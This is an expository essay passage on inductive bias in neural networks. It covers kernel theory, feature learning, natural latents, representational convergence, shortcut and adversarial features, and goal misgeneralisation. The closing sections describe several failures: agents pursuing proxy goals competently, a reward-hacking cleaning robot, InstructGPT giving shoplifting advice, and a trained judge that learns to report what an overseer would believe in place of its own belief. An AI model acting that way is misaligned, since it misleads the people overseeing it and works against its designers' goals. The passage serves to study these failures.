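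Parity, the product of all the bits written as +1 and −1, is an extreme case. Simon and colleagues consider kernels that are unchanged by rotations of the input, such as the neural tangent kernels of fully connected networks. They show that for strings of d bits, where d is odd, any such kernel has a squared error on parity of at least (1 − n/2^(d−1))² after n training examples. With 21 bits and 100,000 examples, the error is at least 0.82. Reducing it to 0.25 would take more than 520,000 examples, a quarter of all possible strings.

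### Soft inductive biases

If a mode's eigenvalue is 0, its learnability stays at 0 however much data there is. A mode with a small positive eigenvalue can still be learned, but it takes more data. In the oatmeal example, the five disfavoured modes have a learnability of 0.31 after four bowls and 0.81 after seven, by the formula.

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues for disfavouring some solutions instead of excluding them, and calls such preferences *soft inductive biases*. His main example fits a curve with a high-order polynomial, with a penalty on each coefficient that grows with the power of x it multiplies. If the data lie on a straight line, the fit is a straight line, because any other perfect fit has a higher penalty. The polynomial can still use higher powers when lower ones fit the data poorly. In his tests on three problems of different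 complexity, a penalised polynomial of order 15 did at least as well as both an unpenalised one of the same order and a quadratic at every training set size.

Wilson thinks that a flexible learner still needs a bias. He expects a learner with a large space of hypotheses and no preference among those that fit the data to overfit, but he argues that this preference need not restrict which hypotheses the learner can consider. As evidence, he cites work on image recognition in which trained transformers responded more consistently to shifted images than convolutional networks did, even though convolution is designed to provide that consistency and the transformers had to learn it.

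### How training changes the kernel

An infinitely wide network cannot acquire a new similarity measure, because its kernel never changes. In *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) measured how far ordinary networks depart from this. They trained convolutional networks on small photographs, froze the kernel at various points, and continued training with the frozen kernel. After three or four passes through the data, the kernel outperformed the initial one by a factor of three. A kernel frozen between 15 and 45 per cent of the way through training did as well as the fully trained network.

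Fort and colleagues found that the kernel changed rapidly at first and then at a slower, steady rate. Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, likewise found that the kernel keeps changing through most of training. They also showed that real networks can improve faster with more data than their initial kernels do. Training the kernel first on a fixed number of examples did not close the gap. *Finite Depth and Width Corrections to the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2019) reports that even a very wide network's kernel changes if the network is deep enough relative to its width.

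Researchers call this change *feature learning*. Lobo, Loureiro and colleagues (2026), in *How does feature learning reshape the function space?*, worked out what happens in a simple case. The inputs have many dimensions, but the target depends on only one direction, w. They trained the first layer of a two-layer network for one large gradient step. If k₀ is the kernel before the step, the kernel afterwards is approximately

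k₁(x, x′) = k₀(Γ^½ x, Γ^½ x′), with Γ = A I + B w wᵀ.

The network therefore stretches inputs along w, then compares them with its old kernel. If only softness affects the taste of papayas, and A is 1 and B is 8, differences in softness count three times as much as before, while differences in colour count the same. A network can learn such targets from a number of examples proportional to the number of dimensions. With that much data, methods with a fixed kernel cannot become arbitrarily accurate.

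The step stretches the inputs along one direction, which is the sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by its label. If soft papayas tend to be tasty and hard ones bad, this sum points towards softness. But if the best papayas are neither hard nor mushy, the soft and hard fruit cancel out, and the sum doesn't point towards softness or hardness. Lobo and colleagues exclude such targets by assumption. So the data determine the new similarity measure, but only through a rule that was fixed in advance and that finds some kinds of structure more easily than others.

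Similar changes occur within individual layers. *Feature learning is decoupled from generalization in high capacity neural networks* (2025) measures the similarity of two inputs in a layer by multiplying the layer's responses to them. *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks* (2026) finds that one training step moves a layer's response to every input x along a shared direction, by an amount F(x). This adds a term proportional to F(x) × F(x′) to the kernel for inputs x and x′, so inputs whose responses move the same way become more similar.

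Once the kernel depends on the labels, predictions are no longer linear in the labels, so the proof that learnabilities add up to n no longer applies. Wolpert's theorem still applies, as it does to cross-validation. If the labels are assigned by coin flips, the network stretches its inputs along a direction that fits those random labels.

### Priors learned from earlier tasks

The similarity scores that a network learns on one task can be useful for another. *Deep Learning for Physicists* contrasts kernel methods, in which people design the features, with *pretraining*, in which a network learns features on one task and reuses them on later ones. Large language models also rely on pretraining.

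Earlier tasks can supply a kernel without anyone deciding in advance which inputs are alike. Suppose 1,000 people taste all eight kinds of oatmeal and label each +1 or −1. The score for each pair of bowls is the share of people who gave both the same label minus the share who did not. If 80 per cent gave two bowls the same label, their score is 0.6. When a new person likes one of these bowls, kernel regression predicts 0.6 for the other, which corresponds to an 80 per cent chance that she likes it.

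Researchers can also choose the earlier tasks to give a network a particular bias. McCoy and Griffiths (2023), in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, started with a Bayesian model whose prior is a distribution over possible languages. They drew many languages from this prior and trained a network on them with *meta-learning*, which searches for initial connection strengths that let the network learn each new language quickly. *Distilling Symbolic Priors for Concept Learning into Neural Networks* (2024) applies the same method to concepts.

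Tarshish and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors"*, object that distillation does not give the network a prior in the usual sense, because it changes only the starting weights and not the training objective. This seems less damaging if the question is whether the network has acquired an inductive bias. The starting weights determine the initial tangent kernel, so changing them can change how labels spread even if the objective stays the same. Tarshish and colleagues also report that the network, unlike genuine Bayesian learners, overfits and generalises poorly to unseen data, which is a more serious problem.

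*Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors* (2025) offers a possible reason. According to an earlier theoretical result, this kind of meta-learning estimates a prior, but that prior depends on the network's architecture. It reflects the best starting point for that network, which need not match the distribution the tasks came from. In *Amortising Inference and Meta-Learning Priors in Neural Networks*, Rochussen and Fortuin (2026) instead learn an explicit prior over the connection strengths from a collection of data sets, so the objection about starting strengths does not apply to their method.

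### What a learned prior takes for granted

*A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (Baxter, 2011; first published in 2000) analyses when a learner can acquire its bias from earlier tasks. The learner chooses among whole hypothesis spaces, looking for one that contains good solutions to many earlier tasks. Baxter proved that a space that does well on enough of these tasks will also do well on new tasks from the same environment. *Theoretical Models of Learning to Learn* (Baxter, 2020) gives the example of handwriting, where recognising each character is a separate task and one way of preprocessing the images suits them all.

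The proof assumes that the tasks come from a single probability distribution and that someone has restricted the collection of hypothesis spaces in advance. Pretraining can therefore replace a designer's choice of similarity scores, but it still requires an assumption about how the tasks are related.

That assumption can fail even when nothing in the earlier data suggests it will. The oatmeal survey is a good guide to a new person from the same population. If she comes from a population where people who like one bowl usually dislike the other, the score of 0.6 is misleading, and surveying another million people from the original population would only make the forecaster more confident in it.

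A learner can also miss what its tasks have in common. If everyone in the survey likes an even number of the eight bowls but tastes are otherwise random, every learned score is close to 0, as with the envelopes. Kernel regression can then only memorise, however many people take the survey.

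## Whether trained networks favour natural properties

A network that learns its similarity scores from data could in principle favour almost any properties. It might favour natural ones in Lewis's sense, so that what it learns about one input carries over to another to the extent that the two share natural properties. We can call this the naturalness hypothesis. If it is true, a network that has seen only green emeralds will predict that the next one is green, even though no engineer programmed it to favour green over grue.

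The hypothesis combines three claims that could be true or false separately:

- Trained networks generalise as if each property had a weight.
- Properties that mark real structure in the world have larger weights.
- The weights are close to the ones that people use.

The kernel theory of Jacot, Simon and their colleagues supports the claim that the weights exist. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argue that networks are converging on a model of reality, which would connect the weights to the world. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, holds that a wide range of learners arrive at roughly the same concepts and that most human concepts are among them. None of them defends all three claims. Wentworth comes closest, but his hypothesis concerns which concepts learners arrive at, not how much each counts when they generalise.

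There is good evidence that the weights exist. In an extremely wide network, the kernel's eigenvalues are weights of this kind, and Fort and colleagues found that a kernel frozen partway through training could do as well as an ordinary trained network. But the existence of weights implies very little, because every kernel has eigenvalues, including one that ranks grue above green. Whether a network favours natural properties depends on which properties get the large eigenvalues.

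### Natural abstractions

Wentworth's *natural abstraction hypothesis* starts from the claim that, for most physical systems, a short summary contains all the information that is relevant far from the system (*Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*). To predict a sled's speed, for example, we need a few quantities, not the position of every atom. According to the hypothesis, people's everyday concepts are summaries of this kind, and many different kinds of learner find approximately the same ones.

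Whether a summary is good depends on what someone wants to know. *Towards a Mathematical Theory of Abstraction* (2021) gives the example of a mass rolling along a frictionless plane, a description that leaves out the plane's atoms. The description is fine for predicting where the mass will go, but useless for studying friction. Wentworth partly avoids this problem by considering only questions about what happens far away, though someone still has to decide what counts as far.

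Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, make the idea precise. A *latent* is a quantity that a model uses to explain its observations. Take two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. A latent is *natural* over them if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: once we know the latent, X₁ tells us nothing more about X₂.
- Redundancy: we can work out the latent from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone.

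Their standard example is the temperature of a gas that has settled in a closed container. We can measure it in any sizeable chunk of the gas. Once we know it, knowing the exact positions of the molecules in one chunk barely helps us predict those in a distant chunk.

Natural latents are useful because we can translate them between models. Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂ but explain them with different latents, A and B, and that both latents satisfy mediation. If A is natural, then B determines A, because we can compute A from either X₁ or X₂ alone. Since X₁ and X₂ are independent given B, A must be independent of itself given B, which is possible only if A has a single possible value once B is known.

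Without redundancy, Alice has no such guarantee. Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent, because X₁ and X₂ are independent once X₁ is known. He could also use X₂, for the same reason. For A to be a function of Bob's latent in both cases, Alice must be able to compute A from either part alone, which is the redundancy condition.

The theorem also holds approximately. Suppose Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then flips it another 1,000 times. She can almost always infer the first batch's majority side from the second batch, with an average remaining uncertainty of 0.058 bits. The theorem guarantees that knowing the coin's bias would leave at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that majority side.

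However, natural latents do not always exist. The three envelopes from earlier, an even number of which contain money, have none. Any two envelopes are independent, so the only variable we can work out from either one alone is a constant. But a constant does not satisfy mediation, because two envelopes together determine the third. A learner can therefore use a regularity that doesn't correspond to any natural latent.

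The assumption that Alice and Bob make the same predictions matters more here, because it rules out disagreements like the one over grue. Let X₁ be the emeralds examined before the date in the definition and X₂ those examined afterwards. Suppose Alice is certain that all emeralds are green or all are blue, and Bob is certain that all are grue or all are bleen. Under Alice's predictions, whether the emeralds are green or blue is a natural latent, because it can be learned from either batch and the batches are independent once it is known. Under Bob's predictions, whether they are grue or bleen is a natural latent for the same reason. The theorem can't be used to decide which of them is right, because it applies only to people who already agree about the second batch.

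A learner also won't necessarily generalise in terms of a natural latent. If Bob memorises every molecule in one chunk of gas, his latent determines the temperature, but he need not use temperature for anything. Wentworth and Lorell expect learners with limited capacity to use natural latents often, because a natural latent is the smallest summary that explains how the parts are related. This conjecture is plausible, but we have to look at actual networks to test it.

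### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Huh and colleagues studied neural networks and proposed that those trained on different data, for different purposes, are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality". They named the hypothesis after Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only shadows of things. In this analogy, photographs and sentences are the shadows, and the networks are supposed to recover the world that produced them.

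"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" (Huh et al., 2024) compares networks by their kernels, which are the similarity scores between pairs of inputs, computed from a layer's responses. Two networks are *aligned* if they give similar scores to the same pairs. These scores affect generalisation because they determine how labels spread between inputs when a linear classifier is trained on that layer. Among 78 vision models, those that could solve more tasks were more aligned with each other.

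Huh and colleagues compared vision models with language models using 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For each picture, they found the ten nearest pictures in the vision model's representations and the ten nearest captions in the language model's, and they scored each pair of models by the average fraction that matched. Better language models had higher scores. The best score was about 0.16, or 1.6 matches out of ten, where chance would give about 0.01. Huh and colleagues left open whether 0.16 means strong alignment with some noise or poor alignment with a lot left to explain.

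They also described an idealised world in which convergence has to happen. The world is a sequence of events, and each kind of sensor records every event in its own way, without losing anything. A learner then trains to distinguish observations that occur close together in time from observations paired at random. At its best, it gives each pair a similarity score equal, up to a constant, to

ln [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))],

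where P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur close together. If a and b each make up 1 per cent of observations, chance alone would put them together in one pair out of 10,000. If they actually occur together in one out of 1,000, the score is ln 10, or about 2.3. Since no sensor loses anything, these probabilities are the same for pictures and for words, so both learners arrive at the same kernel.

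This kernel depends on the world, but it measures how often things occur together, not how much they resemble each other. Knives occur with forks more often than with swords, for instance, although a knife is shaped more like a sword. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) raises another objection, that the statistical model of reality is not a representation, so representations could not converge to it. Huh and colleagues could reply that representations converge to a kernel, and that the statistics of the world determine that kernel.

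Real sensors do lose information. Huh and colleagues concede that words may not convey what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse, and that "I believe in the freedom of speech" is hard to draw. They also suggest that convergence happens partly because networks share a bias towards simple functions, and this bias is stronger in larger networks. But two networks with the same bias could arrive at the same kernel whether or not it matches the world, so their agreement is weaker evidence about the world than it would be without the shared bias.

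### What later tests found

Several groups repeated these measurements in 2026. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić pointed out that larger networks can get higher scores by chance. When a layer has many units and there are few samples, some measures score completely unrelated responses as similar. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Deeper networks have more pairs of layers, so their best match is more likely to be high by chance.

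Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by randomly shuffling the captions among the pictures and repeating the analysis many times. They counted only the similarity in excess of nearly all the shuffled scores. For one common measure, which compares the whole table of similarity scores, the correction reduced the correlation with the language model's quality from 0.86 to 0.45, and the scores no longer rose systematically with model size. The correlation for the nearest-neighbour measure stayed at about 0.85. They concluded that networks increasingly agree on which inputs are neighbours, but not on how far apart they are.

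Koepke, Zverev and colleagues argued in *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) that even this agreement is coarse. With only 1,024 pictures, the ten nearest neighbours of a car may include almost any vehicle, because nothing closer is available. With millions of pictures, the nearest neighbours in a vision model can be cars photographed in the same pose, while those in a language model are captions about the same make. The two sets of neighbours then no longer match, although both are sensible.

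Koepke and colleagues tested this by searching for neighbours in larger collections. For one vision model and one language model, the score fell from 0.135 with 1,024 samples to 0.008 with 15 million, which is still far above chance. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models kept scores of 0.35 to 0.62 in the larger collections, so the drop is not just a result of having more samples. When they instead compared the nearest 1 per cent of each collection, the agreement between pictures and text stayed stable.

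This also explains how Gröger and colleagues could find that local similarity survives. They used ten neighbours out of 1,024, about 1 per cent, so their neighbourhoods were roughly as broad as those for which Koepke and colleagues found stable agreement.

The missing details in captions do not fully explain the difference either. Koepke and colleagues used a language model to write longer and longer descriptions of photographs, but the agreement between pictures and text stopped improving somewhere between 100 and 250 words. They then compared kernels using only the modes with the largest eigenvalues. Agreement between a vision model and a language model was highest, at 0.75, with three modes, and fell to 0.55 as they added the rest. Each network ordered inputs consistently along the remaining modes, but the two networks' orderings differed. In terms of weighted properties, networks trained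 on pictures and on text agree on a few properties with very large weights and disagree on many with smaller ones.

Researchers agree less about whether better language models are still becoming more aligned with vision models. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models and found that the trend levelled off for recent models when ability was measured by reasoning and general knowledge. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, found that the result depends on the captions. Across 21 language models, the correlation between general knowledge and alignment was 0.46 with short, noisy Wikipedia captions and 0.66 with detailed captions written by people. It was still 0.59 after a language model cut the detailed captions to a tenth of their length. Ability at school mathematics had no significant correlation with alignment.

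Herbst and colleagues also found scores above 0.3 for separately trained vision and language models on good captions. These were higher than the scores for CLIP, which was trained to match pictures with text, but well below the score of about 0.5 for two vision models or two language models. Their results do not conflict with the finding that the agreement is coarse, because they too used ten neighbours out of 1,024.

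All of these scores depend on researchers' choice of inputs and measures. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that a representation depends on both the model and its input data, so the model alone is unlikely to explain alignment. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) proposes ranking the possible tests by strength and describing what two models share by which tests they pass. This seems more informative than asking whether networks have converged.

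So different networks share some broad categories, but it's less clear that they learned them from the structure of the world. People chose what to photograph and write about, and they wrote the captions using human categories. Two networks trained on human records could both learn to group dogs together either because dogs are a natural kind or because people often talk about dogs. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) similarly argues that alignment scores cannot establish what a representation is about, and suggests studying how systems use their representations in tasks.

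### Comparisons with human similarity judgements

Colour is one of the clearest cases in which networks and people agree. Huh and colleagues, repeating earlier work, measured how far apart the names of colours are in language models trained only on text. The arrangement closely resembled the way people perceive colours. They found roughly the same arrangement when they counted which colours occur near each other in small photographs. A language model could have learned its arrangement from people's descriptions of colour, but the counts from photographs don't depend on descriptions.

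This is better evidence that networks match people than that they have learned fundamental structure, because the arrangement is the one that human eyes produce.

To measure how similar objects seem to people, psychologists often show them three pictures and ask which is the odd one out. People agree on only about two thirds of these choices, which limits how well any network can predict them. In *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations* (2023), Muttenthaler and colleagues compared such choices with the similarity scores of many vision models. A model's training data and objective affected how well it matched people much more than its size and architecture, which made almost no difference. The models did well on food and animals but badly on some other concepts, such as royalty and sport.

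Muttenthaler and colleagues also used one set of human judgements to learn a linear transformation of each network's features, and it substantially improved the match with two other sets. A linear transformation can stretch or shrink features but cannot add information, so the features already contained much of the information needed to reproduce human similarity judgements, but with the wrong weighting.

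Du and colleagues (2025) collected 4.7 million odd-one-out choices about 1,854 kinds of object from large language models, some of which could also process pictures. They summarised the choices with 66 dimensions, most of which people could easily interpret. Since these models learned from human writing, we would expect their choices to resemble human judgements somewhat even if human categories were arbitrary.

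### Texture, easy features and invisible ones

We can test which of two properties a network weights more heavily by giving it inputs in which they point to different answers. Geirhos and colleagues did this in 2019 with pictures that combined the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People chose the shape about 96 per cent of the time, while a standard convolutional network trained on ImageNet chose it 22 per cent of the time and usually chose the texture.

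The network's architecture did not fix its preference for texture. When Geirhos and colleagues trained the same network on pictures with randomly replaced textures, it classified images by shape 81 per cent of the time. By 2023, a vision transformer with 22 billion parameters, which Google trained on a much larger collection of photographs, did so 87 per cent of the time. The claim that vision models in general recognise objects by texture is therefore out of date. But the early networks classified ordinary photographs accurately while weighting shape and texture very differently from people, so their accuracy did not reveal the difference.

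A network that prefers texture may still be tracking the structure of the world, because elephants do have a distinctive skin. The experiments by Katherine Hermann and colleagues in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2024) are harder to reconcile with the naturalness hypothesis. They separated how well a feature predicts the label from how *available* it is, meaning how easily a network can extract it from the input. Networks often relied on the more available feature even when the other predicted the label better. Linear models had relatively little of this bias, but adding a single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it.

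Suppose we train a network to tell ducks from swans, using photographs in which the background correctly predicts the bird 90 per cent of the time and the shape of the bill always does. A network that weighted features by how well they predict the bird would rely on the bill. But the background may be easier to extract, because it fills most of the picture and the bill fills only a small part. Taking the photographs from closer up would make the bill easier to extract without changing anything about the birds. If this changes which feature the network prefers, naturalness alone cannot explain the preference.

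Networks also use features that people cannot see. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, describes a picture of a panda that a network classified as a gibbon with 99.3 per cent confidence after researchers changed the pixels by amounts too small for people to notice. Pictures designed to fool one network often fool others too, and even lead them to give the same wrong label. This is hard to explain if such mistakes come from each network fitting noise in its training set, as researchers first thought.

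Ilyas and colleagues offered an explanation in 2019. They made tiny alterations to photographs, for example changing pictures of dogs until a network classified them as cats, and then labelled these pictures "cat", although people still saw dogs. A new network trained only on such mislabelled pictures did well on unaltered photographs. It could only have learned to recognise real cats from the alterations, so these must contain patterns that also occur in photographs of cats. When Ilyas and colleagues removed such patterns from a training set, networks trained on what was left were harder to fool but less accurate on unaltered photographs.

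This is strong evidence that these networks don't weight features in closely the same way as people, who give these features no weight. It isn't evidence against the claim that networks track structure in the world, and may even support it, because the features predict the labels of new photographs.

### Artefacts and real patterns

Buckner connects these invisible features with Goodman's riddle. Quine argued that people prefer green to grue because that preference was useful to their ancestors. Buckner points out that this gives people a reason to trust the predicates that come naturally to them, but no reason to think that only those are projectible. A network might have found others that human eyes and brains never needed.

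The network might also have found *artefacts*, which are useful for prediction but come partly from the instrument. A lens flare in a photograph shows where the light came from, but it is not part of the scene. Buckner used to get a migraine aura, a jagged arc across his field of vision, whenever he cycled through a particular forest on a sunny day. The aura predicted perfectly that he was in that forest, but it was not a property of the forest.

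We can't call a feature an artefact just because people can't see it. Some birds have an extra type of colour receptor and can see contrasts in plumage that looks uniformly dark to us. Whether something is an artefact can also depend on our aims, since a film director may add lens flares on purpose.

Buckner suggests investigating which design choices produce which features, as engineers did when they traced a chequerboard pattern in computer-generated images to one setting of the network. He also suggests *triangulation*, or checking whether very different methods find the same feature. The same altered pictures fool many networks, which is preliminary evidence of this kind, but these networks have a lot in common, so they could all produce the same artefact. Buckner notes that we will not know which parts of the design to vary until we know which parts produce which features.

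Finally, he suggests intervening. If Buckner takes medicine for his migraine, the aura goes away but the forest doesn't change. If we paint a dark roof white, it absorbs less heat, so changing a colour affects more than how things look, even though colour may depend partly on the observer. If a network's invisible features let us control something in the world as well as predict it, that would be good evidence that they are not artefacts. Buckner thinks this may be too much to demand of every science, since some can only check that a pattern holds in many situations.

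### Natural or easy for this architecture

The present evidence makes it reasonable to describe trained networks as if they weighted properties. The properties they weight most heavily seem to match broad categories that other networks and people also use, while many of those they weight less do not. The evidence does not establish that networks favour any property because it is natural. A property can be both natural and easy to extract, and only cases where a property is one but not the other can show which of the two a network favours.

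One way to separate the influence of architecture from that of training data is to measure a network's preferences before training. If a randomly initialised network already responds much more strongly to backgrounds than to birds' bills, its later reliance on backgrounds probably comes partly from its architecture. If the preference appears only during training, the data must have contributed, although the network may still have learned the easier of two equally predictive features.

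We can also change how the world is presented to the network without changing the world itself. For example, we could shuffle the pixels of every photograph in the same way. This loses no information, but neighbouring pixels no longer show neighbouring parts of a duck, so a convolutional network loses its main advantage. If a property keeps a large weight under many such changes and in very different architectures, ease of extraction is less likely to explain that weight. However, we should not expect even a natural property to keep a large weight under every change, because some encodings would make it practically impossible to learn.

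The most direct test is to break the connection between the features and see which one still predicts what we care about. For example, if we photograph swans in a car park, the bill still helps identify them but the background no longer does. This test requires a case in which the features disagree, and green and grue never disagree before the date in grue's definition. We could find out which property a network has learned by giving it a picture of a green emerald with a later date attached, but we would have to wait until that date to know which one it should have learned.

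## Goal misgeneralisation as a choice among similarities

A classifier that recognises swans by the background will mislabel some when the background changes. A program that takes actions can fail similarly but with worse results, because it may stay just as skilful while working towards something its designers did not want. Researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*. The program has earned rewards in some situations, and what it does in a new one depends on which of those it treats as similar.

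### Competence with the wrong goal

In *reinforcement learning*, a program called an agent chooses actions and receives numerical rewards, and training adjusts it to earn more of them. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) studied agents that keep their abilities in unfamiliar situations but earn little reward there, because they seem to pursue a *proxy goal* instead of the designers' *intended goal*. During training, pursuing either goal earned much the same reward.

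An agent that misgeneralises its goal does badly by the reward that trained it, so this failure can happen even if the designers chose exactly the right reward. A wrong reward can cause a different failure, in which the agent behaves badly but still earns a high reward. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded for every piece of litter it picks up might learn to tip out the bin and start again.

Goal misgeneralisation is also different from losing competence. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that failed in both ways. It had learned to visit coloured spheres in the correct order, usually by following a partner that knew the order. When the researchers turned its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they instead gave it a partner that always took a wrong order, it got around obstacles as well as before and followed the partner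 from one penalty to the next. It scored far worse than an agent acting at random, although it could observe the penalties.

An agent can be said to have a goal without representing it or wanting anything. Shah and colleagues require only that the agent's behaviour does well at some task and that the agent could do the intended task in the new setting after a little tuning. Langosco and colleagues instead compare two explanations of an agent's path, that it is heading for some goal or that it is following fixed reactions to what is in front of it. In a small grid, this test gave a 99.99 per cent probability of being goal-directed for an agent that walked efficiently to where the goal used to be, and 7 per cent for one that mostly wandered at random.

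It can be hard to tell goal misgeneralisation from a faulty reward. InstructGPT, a language model trained on human ratings, gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. Shah and colleagues suspect that its training included few harmful questions, so that "give an informative answer" fitted the ratings as well as the intended goal did. But its developers had told the raters to put helpfulness before harmlessness, so the raters might have approved of the advice. In that case, the reward was at fault.

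### Two goals that fit the same choices

Goal misgeneralisation is possible when two goals lead to the same actions throughout training but different actions later. Both goals fit the training data equally well, so which one the learner acquires depends on its inductive bias and on chance, such as the random starting weights of a network.

Shah and colleagues illustrate this with an assistant that learns to book flights from the past choices of a traveller, Alice. It scores each flight by a weighted sum of its cost, its number of stops and whether it flies at night. Alice's own weights are −1, −5 and −3, so she dislikes all three. Twice, she chose a non-stop night flight over a one-stop night flight and a one-stop day flight. The three flights cost 7, 4 and 8 units respectively in one case, and 8, 5 and 7 in the other.

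The rival weights 1, −5 and 2 imply the same two choices as Alice's. The flights in the first list score −10, −12 and −13 by Alice's weights, and 9, 1 and 3 by the rival weights. Each list contained only one non-stop flight, so a strong dislike of stops is enough to explain her choices. Now suppose there are two non-stop flights, one by day for 4 and one at night for 9. Alice would take the day flight, but an assistant with the rival weights would book the night flight, because it has learned to prefer expensive night flights.

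### CoinRun

Langosco and colleagues were the first to demonstrate goal misgeneralisation experimentally, in 2021. Their best-known experiment uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which an agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin. The researchers trained a convolutional network on 100,000 levels, all with the coin at the right-hand end next to a wall, and then tested it on levels with the coin in a random place. The agent generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

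A later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), tested such an agent on 50,000 levels with the coin moved. The agent got the coin in 59 per cent of them, but mostly by accident, because the coin often lies on its path. It did only 3.63 per cent better than a program that moved and jumped to the right at random, possibly because it avoided monsters and lava. Shah and colleagues reached the same conclusion by making the coin invisible, which hardly changed the average reward of their own agent.

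A small change in the training levels largely corrected the behaviour. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in 2 per cent of the training levels, agents were much more likely to go for it in the test, and a higher share helped further. In Shah and colleagues' version, varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was enough for agents to find coins elsewhere too.

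"Reach the right-hand end" is itself ambiguous, since the agent could be moving right or looking for the wall. Langosco and colleagues' agent had an *actor* that chose actions and a *critic* that estimated future reward. The critic's estimates were highest when the agent was beside the end wall, whether or not a coin was there. But when the researchers made the wall passable, the actor went through it and kept going right all 114 times it got there. The actor and critic had learned different proxies from the same levels and rewards, which Langosco and colleagues attribute to different inductive biases.

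In another of their experiments, the reward was a yellow diagonal line placed at random in a maze. The test maze contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. When the line did not block the way to the gem, the agent went for the gem 89 per cent of the time, so it generalised by colour rather than shape. This is an error only if the designers wanted the agent to seek lines, and nothing in training indicated whether they did.

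### Asking for the value of six

Goal misgeneralisation does not require a game or even a reward. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, a prompt with ten worked examples. In each, a user wanted the value of an expression with two unknowns, such as *j* + *o* − 6, and the computer asked for the value of each before answering.

Gopher did well on new expressions with one or three unknowns. But when the expression was 6 + 2, it asked what 6 was and answered 8 only after the user replied that it was 6. The prompt included an instruction to give the value as soon as all the variables were known. Gopher added correctly, but it behaved as though the goal were to ask at least one question before answering. All ten examples fit that goal as well as the intended one, which was to ask only for missing values.

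Gopher's connection strengths did not change while it processed the examples, so the bias that led it to produce a question about 6 must have come from the wording of the prompt or from its earlier training on text. If it came from the earlier training, the bias was built in only in the sense that the model had it before this task began.

### What ambiguity alone implies

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves a lemma that covers all these cases. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions. A training environment is ambiguous between the intended goal and a proxy if both have exactly the same best policies under every distribution of situations used in training. The two goals diverge substantially if, under some other distribution, every policy that is best for the proxy is very bad for the intended goal. If both conditions hold, and the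 training method may produce any agent that acts optimally in all the training distributions, then it may produce an agent that pursues the proxy in new situations.

This follows from the definitions. An agent that always does what is best for the proxy also does what is best for the intended goal in training, so the method may produce it. By assumption, this agent does very badly on the intended goal under some distribution. That distribution must be a new one, because the agent does what is best for the intended goal in training.

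The most important assumption is that the training method favours none of the goals that fit the data over the others. This makes the learner equivalent to Mitchell's unbiased learner, with goals in place of labels. A method that strongly favoured coins over directions would not satisfy the assumption. The lemma shows that ambiguous training cannot guarantee the intended goal without a bias that favours it, but it does not give the probability that the agent will pursue the proxy.

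Friedl and colleagues are mainly concerned with honesty. Suppose people train a system to judge whether code is correct, and an engineer rates its answers. If the engineer is always right during training, "say what you believe" and "say what the engineer would believe" can earn the same reward. The two policies give different answers later, on code with errors too subtle for the engineer to notice. If the engineer makes mistakes in training that the system can learn to predict, only imitating the engineer earns the maximum reward. In that case the reward is wrong, and a bias towards honesty no longer helps an agent that maximises it.

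### Levels that separate the goals

Designers can remove the ambiguity by including training situations in which the two goals require different actions. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues call these *distinguishing levels* and show that a few may not be enough (*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, 2025).

Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and a share α of the training levels distinguish the proxy from the intended goal. An agent that always pursues the proxy loses at most 1 on these levels and nothing on the others, so its average reward is at most α below the best possible. Real training finds only an approximately optimal policy. If it can end with any policy within ε of the best, and α is no larger than ε, it can produce an agent that pursues the proxy everywhere. For example, if ε is 0.01, this can happen even when one level in a hundred is distinguishing.

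Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore propose training on the levels where the agent has the most *regret*, meaning the gap between the best possible reward on a level and the agent's own. An adversary looks for such levels while the agent trains on them. If the agent ignores cheese outside its usual corner, the adversary will keep placing it elsewhere. An agent that solved every level perfectly would have zero regret on all of them, so the lowest achievable maximum regret is zero. An agent within ε of that minimum falls short of the best possible reward by at most ε on every level, and therefore on any mixture of those levels it might meet later.

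They tested this with a simulated mouse in three kinds of maze. In one, the cheese was usually in the top left corner, and in another it was usually on a dish. In the third, the mouse had to collect keys and open chests. The mouse trained with few keys and many chests, so collecting every key was a good proxy. With ordinary training on a fixed mixture of levels, the mouse pursued the proxy until the share of distinguishing levels reached about 10 per cent in the corner and chest mazes, and about 1 per cent in the dish maze.

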